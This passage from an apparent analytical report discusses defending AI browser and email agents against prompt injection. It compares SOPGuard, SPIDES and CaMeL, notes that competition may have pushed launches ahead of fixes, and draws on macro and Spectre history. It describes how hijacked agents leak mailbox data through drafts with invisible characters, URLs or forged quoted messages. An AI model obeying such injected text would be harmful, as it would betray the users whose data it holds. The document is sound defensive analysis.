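Site permissions do little for this task because a mailbox contains the private data, the attacker's text and a way to send data out, all on one site. Draft-only email is a better compromise, since the user only has to check the draft quickly and click send. However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked assistant could hide stolen data in a draft using invisible characters, which even a careful user might miss. Both email limits also fail if the agent can load web pages freely, because it can leak data through a web address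 without sending any mail.

### Rules for combining powers

Denying an agent any one part of the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) prevents data theft, but it doesn't prevent attacks like the resignation letter.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to cover them. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy text.
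- **B:** it can access private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should do at most two of these three things in any one session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change data or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. Sending a resignation letter falls under the third, even though it leaks no secrets.

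Meta applies the rule to an email bot, and its options also fit the invoice task. Removing A means the bot reads mail only from trusted senders. It can still answer the printing company if the company is on the list, and a stranger's forwarding attack never reaches it. But it can't deal with a new supplier, and an attacker who takes over a trusted supplier's account can still reach it. Removing B means keeping the bot out of the real mailbox, which makes the task impossible. Removing C means the bot can write only to trusted recipients, or a person must check each draft.

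An agent can sometimes switch from one combination of powers to another during a session. For example, it could research a supplier on the open web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the user's files. It might still have an injection from the web in its memory, but it would have no way to send the files out.

Meta warns that the rule isn't enough on its own. A user may approve a dangerous action without thinking, and the rule doesn't prevent spam or false answers. It also works poorly for background agents, which often need all three properties when nobody is available to supervise them.

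Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out a stricter rule in a discussion on the social network X. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to those of that person. David C calls this "attractively simple" and argues that since a random outsider shouldn't get access to privileged tools, a model reading that outsider's email shouldn't either.

Under this rule, the agent could open the invoice and tell the user what it contains. It could no longer search the mailbox or send mail in the user's name, because the printing company can't do those things either. The forwarding attack would therefore fail, though a fake invoice could still fool the user. The user would have to write the reply, or a separate program that hadn't read the invoice could send a standard one.

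The rule would be awkward in a busy inbox, because opening one newsletter would take away most of the agent's powers. Software could avoid this by starting a new session for each message. It would also need to identify who wrote each passage, which is hard when one email quotes several others. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's most effective attack forged a message from the user inside a quoted thread, so software that relied on the name attached to a quotation would give the attacker the user's privileges.

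Ordinary logins don't make these distinctions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

### Keeping websites apart

Google's Agent Origin Sets are lists of approved sites for Chrome's agent. Google had built only part of this system when it launched the agent. The planning model proposes websites for a task, and a separate gating function selects the relevant ones. In the full design Parker describes, Chrome doesn't give the model embedded frames from unapproved sites, so an unrelated advertisement on the page can't inject instructions. The gating function receives no web content, which protects it from direct injection.

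Once Chrome has a list of approved sites, it can enforce part of that list in code, for example by never sending text from an unapproved site to the model. But a variant of Google's critic model helps decide which sites belong on the list, so the protection still depends partly on a model's judgement.

Agent Origin Sets would do little to protect the invoice task in webmail, because the agent needs to read and type on the webmail site and the forwarding attack needs only that same access. Chrome's request for approval before the agent sends a message would help more.

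SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into an open-source agentic browser called BrowserOS, applies the same-origin policy to the agent itself. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label showing which site it came from.
2. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, the model identifies which stored texts it used. SOPGuard gives the new text all of their labels.
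3. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's site.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

If the labels are correct, the agent can't type one site's data into another site without the user's approval. The labelling is the weak point, because the model that does it may be under attack. Wang and colleagues could have avoided this by labelling all new text with every site the agent had visited, but that would have caused many false alarms. With two capable OpenAI models, the labels scored at least 0.955 for agreement with human labels, where 1 is a perfect match. A smaller model did worse. Attacks aimed at the labelling increased violations only slightly, though the researchers accept that stronger attacks may be possible.

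SOPGuard seemed to reduce the agent's performance very little. On one collection of web tasks, the score with GPT-5.4 fell from 32.8% to 32.4%. None of the differences across four sets of tasks was statistically significant, and the agent took only 2% to 6% longer.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests hide how much legitimate work access limits can block, because none of their legitimate tasks require moving data between sites. If a test includes only harmful transfers, a system that blocks every transfer appears to lose no usefulness. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, built 28 linked websites and wrote 56 legitimate tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites. They also wrote 56 attacks, some of which stay within a single site.

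They then tested the defences against a worst-case attacker, who could choose the model's response whenever the model received the attacker's text. This measures how much protection the limits provide if the model doesn't resist at all. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. SOPGuard's code alone therefore leaves large gaps, though these rates don't estimate how often it would fail in normal use, since real models refuse many injections.

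Most importantly, SOPGuard checks only transfers between sites. A hijacked agent could post someone's account details in a public comment on the same site, or email the user's contracts to an attacker from the same mailbox, without triggering a warning. Zverev and colleagues conclude that restoring the same-origin policy is not sufficient for safety. They also conclude that it is not necessary, because people often have good reasons to move data between sites. For example, someone might ask an agent to copy laptop specifications from several shops into a notes app.

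Limits like these also depend on the browser itself being secure. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues tested two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions. They found that in all nine, an attacker who had taken over the process displaying a web page could give commands to the agent.

### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

Another approach lets the agent use untrusted text but prevents that text from determining its actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to do this, including the plan-first agent.

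The simplest of the six is an action selector. The model turns the user's request into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results, so no email could hijack it. It could open a search for the printing company's invoices, but it couldn't read or reply to one.

A "map-reduce" design can do more. A separate model reads each email and can answer only yes or no to whether it is the invoice. Ordinary code could then send a standard reply promising payment to the sender of the matching email. An attacker could get that reply by making a malicious email pass as the invoice, but the email couldn't affect how the agent treated any others. The reply also couldn't confirm the amount, because a yes or no answer doesn't include it.

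Another design removes the user's prompt from the model's memory once it is no longer needed. This helps when the user is the attacker or has pasted in a malicious prompt, so it matters less for browser and email agents.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, belongs to the most flexible group. It combines a program written in advance with two separate models and labels on the data. For the invoice task, a system of this kind would work as follows:

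1. A planning model reads the user's request but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the latest invoice from the printing company, extracts the amount and replies to the sender.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs to understand an email, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which can't use any tools.
3. The quarantined model returns the amount, and the software stores it under a name such as "amount". The planning model can say where the amount should go but never sees the stored text, which might contain an injection.
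4. The software tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each action, ordinary code checks these labels against a security policy and stops anything the policy forbids.

The forwarding attack fails because the program has no step that forwards contracts, and no email can add one. This holds even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model. The guarantee requires that the user's request be free of injected text and that the policy be correct. Zverev and colleagues point out that every tool must also label its results and have a well-defined effect.

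An attacker can still corrupt the data the program uses. If the quarantined model reads other confidential emails while drafting the reply, an injection could make it hide their contents in the draft, and the labels would have to catch the leak. If the program takes the reply address from the text of the invoice, the attacker can choose the address. If the fake invoice turns up in the search, the agent will confirm it, because these designs restrict what the agent does with a claim but don't check whether it is true. An agent that replied only to an address already in the company's supplier records would be much safer.

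Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email assistant that plans first would be nearly as useful in most cases, because the choice and order of its steps rarely need to depend on untrusted data. That seems right for the invoice, but less so for a request to deal with everything that came in overnight. Their claim is also a judgement about design, and they didn't measure how many tasks would fail.

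### Do safe limits remove the reason to use an agent?

The strictest limits stop agents from reading people's mail and acting on it, which is what people want them to do. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome for financial accounts, legal documents, health information or work accounts that contain sensitive company data. It also advises against using it on sites containing other people's personal information, which would rule out almost any mailbox. Someone who followed all this advice would be fairly safe, but would lose many of the uses that Anthropic promotes, such as drafting replies to email and working in internal company systems.

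The best measurements suggest that strict limits needn't hamper agents much. Zverev and colleagues adapted the approach behind CaMeL to browsers, where it is harder to apply. An email tool has a clear function, such as sending a message, but a browser's click command might open a link or delete an account.

In the SPIDES system, website operators label each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and specify which sites may receive its private parts. Users list the operators they trust and have accounts only on those operators' sites. SPIDES withholds untrusted and private text from the planning model until the model requests it. Once the model has received untrusted text, SPIDES prompts the user to approve any click on a site where the user might have an account.

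No attacks succeeded against SPIDES in the worst-case test, and it completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the legitimate tasks, depending on the model. UCM, an earlier system that also hides untrusted text, let through 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks and completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model.

The loss from SPIDES is smaller than those completion rates suggest, because agents without it also failed some tasks. Either the unprotected agent or SOPGuard had the best completion rate with three of the five models, and SPIDES had the best with the other two, partly because hiding passwords from Claude Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 prevented some safety refusals. So on these tasks, a much safer agent could be nearly as useful as an unrestricted one, and occasionally more useful.

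However, users would have to give more approvals. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. People spent 33 seconds on the best confirmation prompt in the Hossain study, and at that rate SPIDES's approvals would take about a minute per task. The invoice task could need more approvals than average, because the agent would probably have to read some subject lines to find the right email, and after that SPIDES would ask about every click in the mailbox.

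The researchers also assumed an ideal user who always distinguishes safe requests from dangerous ones. Real users sometimes get this wrong, so some attacks would get past SPIDES. SPIDES would need website operators to label their pages correctly and keep the labels up to date. The researchers compare these labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide, but a webmail company would have a stronger reason to do the work than a small shop.

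For an individual user, a limit that stops every attack is worth having if

$$f \times V < q \times p \times L,$$

where *f* is the share of tasks the limit prevents, *V* is the value of a task, and the right-hand side is the expected loss per task from hijackings. Suppose a limit prevents one task in ten and each task is worth $1, so it costs 10 cents per task. In the earlier invented example, the average expected loss was $0.00025, so the limit would cost 400 times what it saved. For the targeted chief executive, whose expected loss was $50 per task, it would be an obvious bargain.

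This calculation leaves out the harm to people whose messages are in the mailbox, and attacks may become more common. Even so, it shows why a vendor might not want to impose its strictest setting on everyone. Limits that prevent almost no tasks, such as holding an email for the user to send, are easier to justify as the default. An agent can compare train times almost as well when logged out, but it has to be logged in to answer email, so it makes sense to set limits by task.

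### What companies had adopted by late 2026

| Limit | Adoption |
|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | Atlas offered it until OpenAI closed the browser in August 2026 |
| Site permissions and company allowlists | Claude in Chrome has both |
| Separate modes for reading and acting | ChatGPT's Chrome extension has them |
| User sends each email draft | Microsoft requires this for Copilot drafts in Outlook |
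| Stored web pages only | ChatGPT offers this in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting |
| Agent Origin Sets | Google started with a simpler version in Chrome |
| SOPGuard | Researchers built it into a version of BrowserOS |
| SPIDES | Researchers have published the code |

The ChatGPT extension separates reading from acting fairly clearly. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, reports that its Chat mode only reads open tabs, while its Work mode can also fill in forms, send messages and download files. For the invoice task, a cautious user could find the bill in Chat mode and write the reply themselves.

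OpenAI has extended Lockdown Mode to personal accounts, including free ones, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks*. But OpenAI says most users don't need it, so most will probably never turn it on.

Some companies also keep secrets from the model without blocking the task. Claude in Chrome can use the password manager 1Password, which fills in logins directly so that the model never receives the password. This stops an injection from making the agent reveal the password, but a hijacked agent can still misuse the account after sign-in. Anthropic therefore recommends a separate browser profile that isn't signed in to sensitive accounts, though users have to set this up themselves.

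Google Cloud describes Chrome's User Alignment Critic as "partially inspired" by CaMeL. But the critic is a model making a judgement, so a convincing description of a harmful action could fool it. CaMeL's guarantee comes from ordinary code that runs a fixed program, and such a description couldn't add a step to that program.

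## Does competition push launches ahead of fixes?

Working code already exists for several limits that would make agents safer, but most vendors launched without them. When the University of Washington announced her team's results, Franziska Roesner said, "Companies are pushing out these browsers because they're under competitive pressure." She added that how to make the browsers safe is still an open question.

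Hart reports in *AI browsers are a cybersecurity time bomb* that Hamed Haddadi, a professor at Imperial College London, calls "the market rush" the biggest immediate threat from AI browsers because companies haven't tested them thoroughly. Haddadi is also chief scientist at Brave, which competes with those companies. Snow concludes in *AI web browsers are here. They're not safe* that "being first apparently matters more than being safe".

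None of the three sources identifies a launch that a company moved up because of a rival. They infer the rush from what the companies stood to gain and how close together the products launched.

### What a browser is worth

Chrome has about 3 billion users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when Snow wrote in January 2026, and many of them reached it through Chrome, so OpenAI depended on a competitor's product. With its own browser, OpenAI could keep data that would otherwise go to Google, and perhaps sell advertising. Advertising brings in nearly three-quarters of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Chrome is important to that business, according to InnovationAus' *OpenAI to release web browser in challenge to Google Chrome*.

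Perplexity bid $34.5 billion for Chrome in 2025. The company's chief business officer said a browser gives AI companies "a much bigger surface area" and far more context about users. The access to email, documents and accounts that provides this context also makes a hijacked agent dangerous.

Companies launched browser agents in quick succession. Perplexity released Comet in July 2025, Anthropic began its Chrome pilot in August, and OpenAI launched Atlas in October, the same week that Microsoft promoted Copilot Mode for Edge. Google's auto browse followed in January 2026. Hart reports that the Swedish startup Strawberry was openly courting "disappointed Atlas users" within days of the Atlas launch. By September 2026, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) listed agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude's extension that a single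 kind of attack might manipulate.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AI a "rare once-a-decade opportunity" to rethink the browser, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). Investors took the threat to Google seriously. Fortune (2025) reported that Alphabet's shares fell 3.6% on the news before closing down 2.2%.

Chrome has hardly suffered since, carrying 68.6% of human web traffic in the third quarter of 2026, against 17.8% for Safari and 6.9% for Edge, according to TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026*. These figures may count some newer browsers as Chrome, since Atlas and others use its open-source code. Even so, the new browsers have not displaced Chrome, and several vendors now put their agents inside it.

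### Why OpenAI closed Atlas

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Atlas, its standalone browser, which was due to stop working on 9 August. Its functions moved to a browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app, a separate browser on OpenAI's servers, and an updated Chrome extension. OpenAI had already tried a built-in browser in Codex, its coding app, which gained one in April, according to Hall in *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser*.

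In its announcement, OpenAI presented the change as building on what it had learned from Atlas, but its executives had been more direct about the commercial reasons. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, reportedly told staff that the company had become "distracted by side quests" and that Anthropic's growing popularity should be a "wake-up call" (Wall Street Journal, cited in Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*). In April 2026 its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, also described a future without side quests and fragmented interfaces, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*.

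Atlas also trailed its main rival, Comet. In May 2026, Comet accounted for about 47% of measured web traffic from agents and Atlas for 20.3%, according to figures from the security company HUMAN Security cited by PPC Land. Meanwhile, more than 5 million people a week were using Codex, over a million of them for work other than software development. OpenAI had good reason to put its browsing agent in Codex.

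OpenAI did not give security as a reason for discontinuing its browser. Its support page mentions security updates only to explain why people shouldn't keep using it. OpenAI also did not give up on agents that browse. *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the move as a change of strategy.

The move may still have helped security a little. People who use the Chrome extension get Google's browser updates, and Trail of Bits found many agentic browsers weeks or months behind on those updates. But OpenAI must still maintain the browser in its desktop app, and the extension puts the agent in the browser where many people keep their everyday logins.

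Competition with Anthropic seems to have had mixed effects on security at OpenAI. Simo complained that fragmentation made it "harder to hit the quality bar we want", and fewer products should be easier to secure. But the rivalry also encouraged OpenAI to launch an agent that can work for hours across a person's files, email and browser.

### How rivalry can make everyone ship early

Companies can all end up launching early even if each would prefer that they all waited. Suppose two companies are competing for customers worth $10 million. If they launch at the same time, they get $5 million each. If one launches early and the other waits, the early one gets $8 million and the other gets $2 million. Launching early also costs a company *x*, in millions of dollars, for repairs, compensation and lost trust after hijackings. One company's profit is then:

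| | Rival waits | Rival launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 5 | 2 |
| Company launches early | 8 − *x* | 5 − *x* |

A company makes more money by launching early than by waiting if *x* is less than 3, whatever its rival does. If *x* is 1, both companies launch early and make $4 million each, although they would have made $5 million each if both had waited. If *x* is 4, both wait.

Harm to users appears in the table only through *x*. If hijackings cost users $20 million but the company bears only $1 million of that, it still launches. Making the company bear more of the loss raises *x* and gives it a reason to wait.

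A careful company might argue that waiting would achieve little because its customers would move to a less careful rival. That could be true, but every competing company can make the same argument, and it is much weaker for a market leader.

The size of the reward for launching first is unclear. Comet came before Atlas and had more than twice its share of agent traffic, but Comet was free, while Atlas's agent required a subscription. Anthropic took a year to move its extension from pilot to general release, yet its growth alarmed OpenAI. Much of that growth probably had nothing to do with browsers, but the slower browser launch evidently didn't prevent it. Still, companies based their launch decisions on what they expected at the time, and Altman expected a once-a-decade opportunity.

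### Launches that followed known flaws

Perplexity's case is the most troubling. It made its Comet browser free to everyone in October 2025, although Brave had reported an account takeover and found the fixes incomplete. By then the press had been predicting an OpenAI browser for almost three months, and OpenAI released Atlas 19 days later. Perplexity had an obvious reason to hurry, but nobody outside the company knows whether that decided the date.

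The pattern continued in 2026. OpenAI declined the University of Washington's report on Atlas and then moved the agent into a new app. Anthropic made its extension generally available in August, after LayerX had judged its patch for the BioShocking attack a failure. By then, Anthropic had also added an action check that might stop the attack.

Trail of Bits describes the "rapid, bolt-on integration" of agents into browsers. The late security updates it found could be due to haste, or to the difficulty a small company would have maintaining a browser even without competitors.

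Other launches look less like a race. Perplexity paid outside testers to attack Comet before its first release. Anthropic began with a small pilot, though it let in every paying subscriber within four months. Google released auto browse three months after Atlas came out, and only to American subscribers.

Google's caution also fits the competition argument, since a company with two-thirds of the market has less to gain and more to lose from a risky launch than a challenger does. But Google launched with only part of its system for keeping websites apart. It wanted to try out the limits on real tasks first, which was a reasonable engineering argument, but a company in a hurry might give the same reason.

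Mozilla and Brave fit this argument less well. They compete for the same users with far smaller shares than Chrome, yet their products were among the most restricted that the University of Washington tested. Competitive pressure didn't force every company to ship a powerful agent, but it may be making these two less cautious. Brave was developing its own agent, and Snow reports that Mozilla, which built its brand on trust, has announced an "AI Window" for Firefox.

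### Why the timing proves little

Several companies' language models became good enough to operate a browser at about the same time, so the companies would probably have released similar products within months of one another even if they had ignored their rivals.

Companies also plan products long before the public hears of them. On 9 July 2025, the day Comet first appeared, Cai, Hu and Tong (2025) reported in *OpenAI to release web browser in challenge to Google Chrome* that OpenAI's browser was due "in the coming weeks". OpenAI was therefore building it before Comet had any public success to copy. The browser then took more than three months to launch. OpenAI may have spent that time on security, or on basic features such as tabs.

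If prompt injection can never be fully solved, even a company with no rivals would have to choose between launching with the flaw and never launching. In that case, competition can't explain why companies launched without a complete fix, though it could explain why they launched before adding protections they already knew how to build, such as separating the agent's access to different sites or holding outgoing emails for the user to send.

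Better evidence would come from inside the companies:

- a launch date that moved forward after a rival's announcement
- a security team's request for more time, and the reason managers gave for refusing it
- a list of protections planned for launch that arrived only afterwards

A company could also defend itself by showing that it had postponed a release after a failed test while a competitor went ahead. Outsiders could check whether companies leave more reported flaws unfixed when they launch around the same time as a rival. But there have been perhaps a dozen major launches, by companies with very different products, so the comparison would be suggestive at best.

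Competition probably brought some launches forward. The commercial incentive was strong, and Perplexity's expansion is hard to justify on security grounds. But nobody has shown that a particular company would have waited for a particular protection if its rivals had waited too.

### Can security sell?

In principle, competition could also make agents safer, because customers might choose the vendor with the best protection. This only works if they care about security and can recognise it.

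A poll published with Horne's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026) asked readers for their biggest concern about AI handling actions in apps. Of 890 votes, 42% were for privacy, 36% for reliability and mistakes, and 15% for security. This suggests that a vendor might attract more people by promising an agent that books the right flight than one that resists prompt injection. However, readers of a phone website who choose to vote aren't typical customers, and an injection that steals someone's email is a privacy problem too.

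Customers can check whether an agent booked the right flight, but not whether it would resist a future malicious email. To them, an agent that has never been attacked looks the same as one that has resisted several attacks. They often notice security measures only when those measures get in the way, as extra prompts or blocked sites. According to Snow, Gartner warned that the default settings of AI browsers put user experience ahead of security, which is what one would expect if customers notice only user experience.

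When buyers can't tell secure agents from insecure ones, competition can drive out the secure ones. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for bad used cars. Suppose people would pay $30 a month for a secure agent and $10 for an insecure one. If they think half the agents on sale are secure, they will pay about $20 for any of them. A secure agent that costs $22 a month to run then loses about $2 a month per customer, while an insecure one that costs $8 makes about $12. The vendor of the secure agent has to cut its safeguards or leave the market.

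The market for agents isn't quite that bad, because some buyers employ specialists. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT Work describes security features for organisations, including controls over which tools the agent can use, records of its actions, and a model that reviews important actions before they happen. Gartner's advice to block AI browsers also gives vendors a commercial reason to improve them, since companies that follow it won't buy them. People at home benefit when vendors give everyone the same safeguards, but they have no administrator to set the controls.

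Rivals also have a reason to expose each other's faults. Brave found and published serious weaknesses in Comet, and Anthropic's reports compare how well its own and competitors' models resist prompt injection. Both companies choose comparisons that suit them, but customers learn more than they would if each vendor discussed only its own product. An independent test of finished browser agents, repeated with new attacks, would be even more useful.

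A promise to repay users' direct losses would also help customers tell secure vendors from insecure ones. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that one in 100,000 tasks meets an attack and each successful attack costs $5,000. Over a million tasks, a vendor whose agent obeys 0.08% of attacks would expect to pay about $40, while one whose agent obeys 11.2% would expect to pay $5,600. The less secure vendor would therefore pay 140 times as much to make the same promise, and customers wouldn't need to understand either company's tests. The promise would be a poorer guide to silent leaks, because people can't claim for a theft they never notice.

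## What happened when earlier software shipped with flaws that could not be fixed?

Companies had shipped security flaws they didn't know how to remove before prompt injection. Office macros, ActiveX controls, the Spectre processor flaw and forged email all exposed people to attacks that no simple patch could stop. The software stayed in use, and its makers eventually found ways to reduce the danger, which took months in one case and decades in others.

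### Office macros

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. It might build a monthly report from a spreadsheet, but it can also install malicious software. Microsoft couldn't fix this with a patch, because macros are meant to run programs. An early macro virus, Concept, appeared in 1995.

At first Microsoft let users decide whether to enable a document's macros, through a box that Office 97 could display. In *Protecting Office Documents from Macro Viruses*, Microsoft conceded that the box's usefulness depended on how well the user knew the document, and that disabling macros would break legitimate documents that needed them.

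In March 1999 the Melissa virus spread by email in Word documents. It disrupted thousands of companies, according to *The Melissa Computer Virus Demonstrates Urgent Need for Stronger Protection* (Rhodes, 1999). The cleanup cost an estimated $80 million (HSToday, *An $80 Million Cyber Crime in 1999 Foreshadowed Modern Threats*). Almost two months later, the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, could cite a count of more than 300 affected organisations but had no equivalent figure for federal agencies (GAO, 1999). It called for a proper reporting system, which browser and email agents also lack today.

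Microsoft later disabled macros by default, and macro viruses almost died out, according to CIO's *Microsoft adds macros lockdown feature in Office 2016*. But users could still turn macros on with one click. Sophos' *That didn't last* describes how criminals learned to include a plausible reason for doing so in malicious documents, often with an arrow pointing at the button. By March 2016, 98% of the Office-targeted threats that Microsoft's email protection service detected used macros, according to Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection*. Microsoft responded with a setting, off by default, that let administrators block macros in files from the internet without giving users a button to override the block.

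A criminal group spread malware called Emotet through Word documents posing as invoices, shipping notices and information about COVID-19. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* says the documents could prompt victims to "enable macros". Emotet infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021 and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, according to the US Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. In 2017, it shut down a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks, which cost more than $1.4 million.

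In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would block macros from the internet by default because users could still enable them by clicking a button, according to its explanation quoted by Thurrott. It began the change in April, paused it in July after complaints from users, and resumed it later that month (Malwarebytes, 2022). The block reached the last affected program in August 2024, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. A determined user can still unblock a file through its properties, but the warning no longer has an "Enable" button. Sophos' *Office macro security on-again-off-again feature now back on again* puts the wait for this default at 20 to 25 years.

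Criminals' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, according to Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022). Most users didn't yet have the macro block, so criminals seem to have reacted to Microsoft's announcements. Over the same months, the number of campaigns using shortcut files or container files, which bundle other files together, rose by nearly 175%. Containers were attractive because a document taken out of one could lose the label Office used to identify files from the internet. NCSC Ireland (2022) also described new tactics that attackers had to adopt because of the change.

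CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros* (2023) reports that macros had almost vanished from the campaigns Proofpoint tracked by early 2023. One group that had relied on them almost exclusively was trying up to six methods in a month. Microsoft's macro block made criminals work harder, but email attachments were still unsafe.

### ActiveX controls

From 1996, a web page could use Internet Explorer to install and run a kind of Windows program called an ActiveX control. In August 2000, twenty experts, including staff from Microsoft and the National Security Agency, met to discuss the risks. *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000), published by CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that a control ran without a sandbox, a restricted area that confines a program, and could do anything the user could.

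Microsoft relied on digital signatures and user consent. A signature showed who had produced a control and that nobody had altered it since, and the user then decided whether to trust the producer. CERT/CC pointed out that a signature did not show whether the producer was honest or competent.

The experts knew of very few deliberately malicious controls. They worried more about attackers misusing legitimate ones, a form of the confused deputy problem. Signatures could even help attackers, who could offer victims an old control with a known flaw and a valid signature. CERT/CC's *Office 2000 UA Control incorrectly marked safe for scripting* (2000) describes one of Microsoft's own controls that a web page or email could use to turn off Office's macro warnings and then run arbitrary code.

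Microsoft could patch individual ActiveX controls, though not always completely. CERT/CC's *HHControl Object (showHelp) may execute shortcuts embedded in help files* (2000) warns that one patch left other ways to exploit the same control. The design was harder to fix, because controls were useful for reaching parts of the computer that a sandbox would have blocked. CERT/CC accepted that some functions couldn't be made secure.

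Administrators could limit the damage by approving certain ActiveX controls or by setting a "kill bit", which stopped Internet Explorer from loading a particular control. Other settings were less precise, and a user who wanted to run one control marked unsafe for web pages had to allow all such controls. In June 2004 CERT suggested that people "use a different web browser" and listed ActiveX among its reasons, according to a copy of the advice kept by Mozilla. Microsoft left ActiveX out of Edge, the browser it released in 2015 to replace Internet Explorer.

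The experts at the workshop thought the benefits to companies and governments were large enough that policies should aim for "risk management" rather than "risk avoidance", so they didn't want a ban. Vendors of browser agents now make a similar argument.

### Spectre

Researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in processors, in January 2018. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of fast memory. A program can detect those traces by measuring how long it takes to read data. A script on a malicious page could use this to work out another website's data if the browser handled both sites in the same process (a running program with its own memory).

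Browser makers couldn't fix this in the usual way, because the weakness was in the hardware and the guessing makes processors much faster. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, describe three responses:

- **Blunter clocks.** Browsers gave scripts less precise timers and disabled a feature called SharedArrayBuffer, which could serve as a clock. This disrupted honest web applications, including AutoCAD, and attackers had other ways to measure time.
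- **Changes to how browsers run scripts.** These blocked some variants of the attack but slowed certain tasks by up to 15%, and new variants kept appearing.
- **Site Isolation.** Chrome put each website in a separate process, so that a successful attack would find little worth stealing.

Google chose Site Isolation and turned it on for desktop users within about six months. It could move that quickly because its engineers had spent years building the system to contain other attacks. They had also released it in stages, first with a change that affected only about 1% of page loads, then as an option for companies to isolate selected sites, and finally for everyone. At each stage they learned what the change would break. Unlike the successive versions of Claude in Chrome, none of these stages gave the software more freedom to act.

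The system took almost 450,000 lines of code and increased Chrome's memory use by 9% to 13%, but slowed page loading by less than 2.25%. Once it was running, Google restored the precise timers and SharedArrayBuffer. The protection still doesn't cover images or video from other sites, and attacks that cross from one process to another require separate defences in the hardware and operating system.

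Other browsers and devices took longer. Chrome on Android got a version that covered sites where users log in, according to Chromium's developer notes. Firefox began its rollout more than three years after Spectre became public. The Hacker News (2021) quotes a Mozilla engineer who called separate processes the only way to provide the necessary protection.

Reis and colleagues justify this work by citing attacks that researchers had demonstrated rather than a count of victims, and Google redesigned its browser without waiting for a known theft. Google also aimed to treat the whole process that displays a page "as untrusted" (Google, 2018). David C's advice to assume that an attacker may control the model applies the same principle to agents.

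### Forged email

The 1982 email standard let senders put any address in the "From" line. No single company could change that, because thousands of organisations ran their own mail servers. A server that rejected every unverified message would have blocked most of its users' legitimate mail.

Engineers added checks later. SPF, standardised in 2006, lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM, which followed in 2007, adds a digital signature. A group of companies published DMARC in 2012. It ties those checks to the address the reader sees and lets the domain's owner ask other servers to reject messages that fail.

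Adoption of SPF, DKIM and DMARC was slow because a domain's owner had to do the work, while much of the benefit went to strangers who would otherwise have received forgeries. Strict settings could also block legitimate forwarded messages. Google and Yahoo didn't begin requiring all three from bulk senders until 2024, 42 years after the original email standard.

Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, still cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime. Complaints rose from 21,442 to 24,768 in a year, according to Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, and the average loss in 2025 was about $123,000 per complaint.

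Better authentication would prevent only some of this. The category includes fraud from hacked accounts, whose messages pass every check because they come from the right server. A criminal can also register a domain that looks like a supplier's and authenticate it properly. Like an ActiveX signature, these checks show where something came from but not whether to believe it. For the same reason, the fake invoice could fool even an agent that tracks the origin of every sentence. Calling the supplier before paying might do more than another check on the email.

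### SQL injection, where a complete fix existed

SQL injection shows that a complete fix doesn't help much until developers use it. Researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, and parameterised queries stop it completely. Yet David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. Developers adopted safer tools and defaults only after a decade of breaches.

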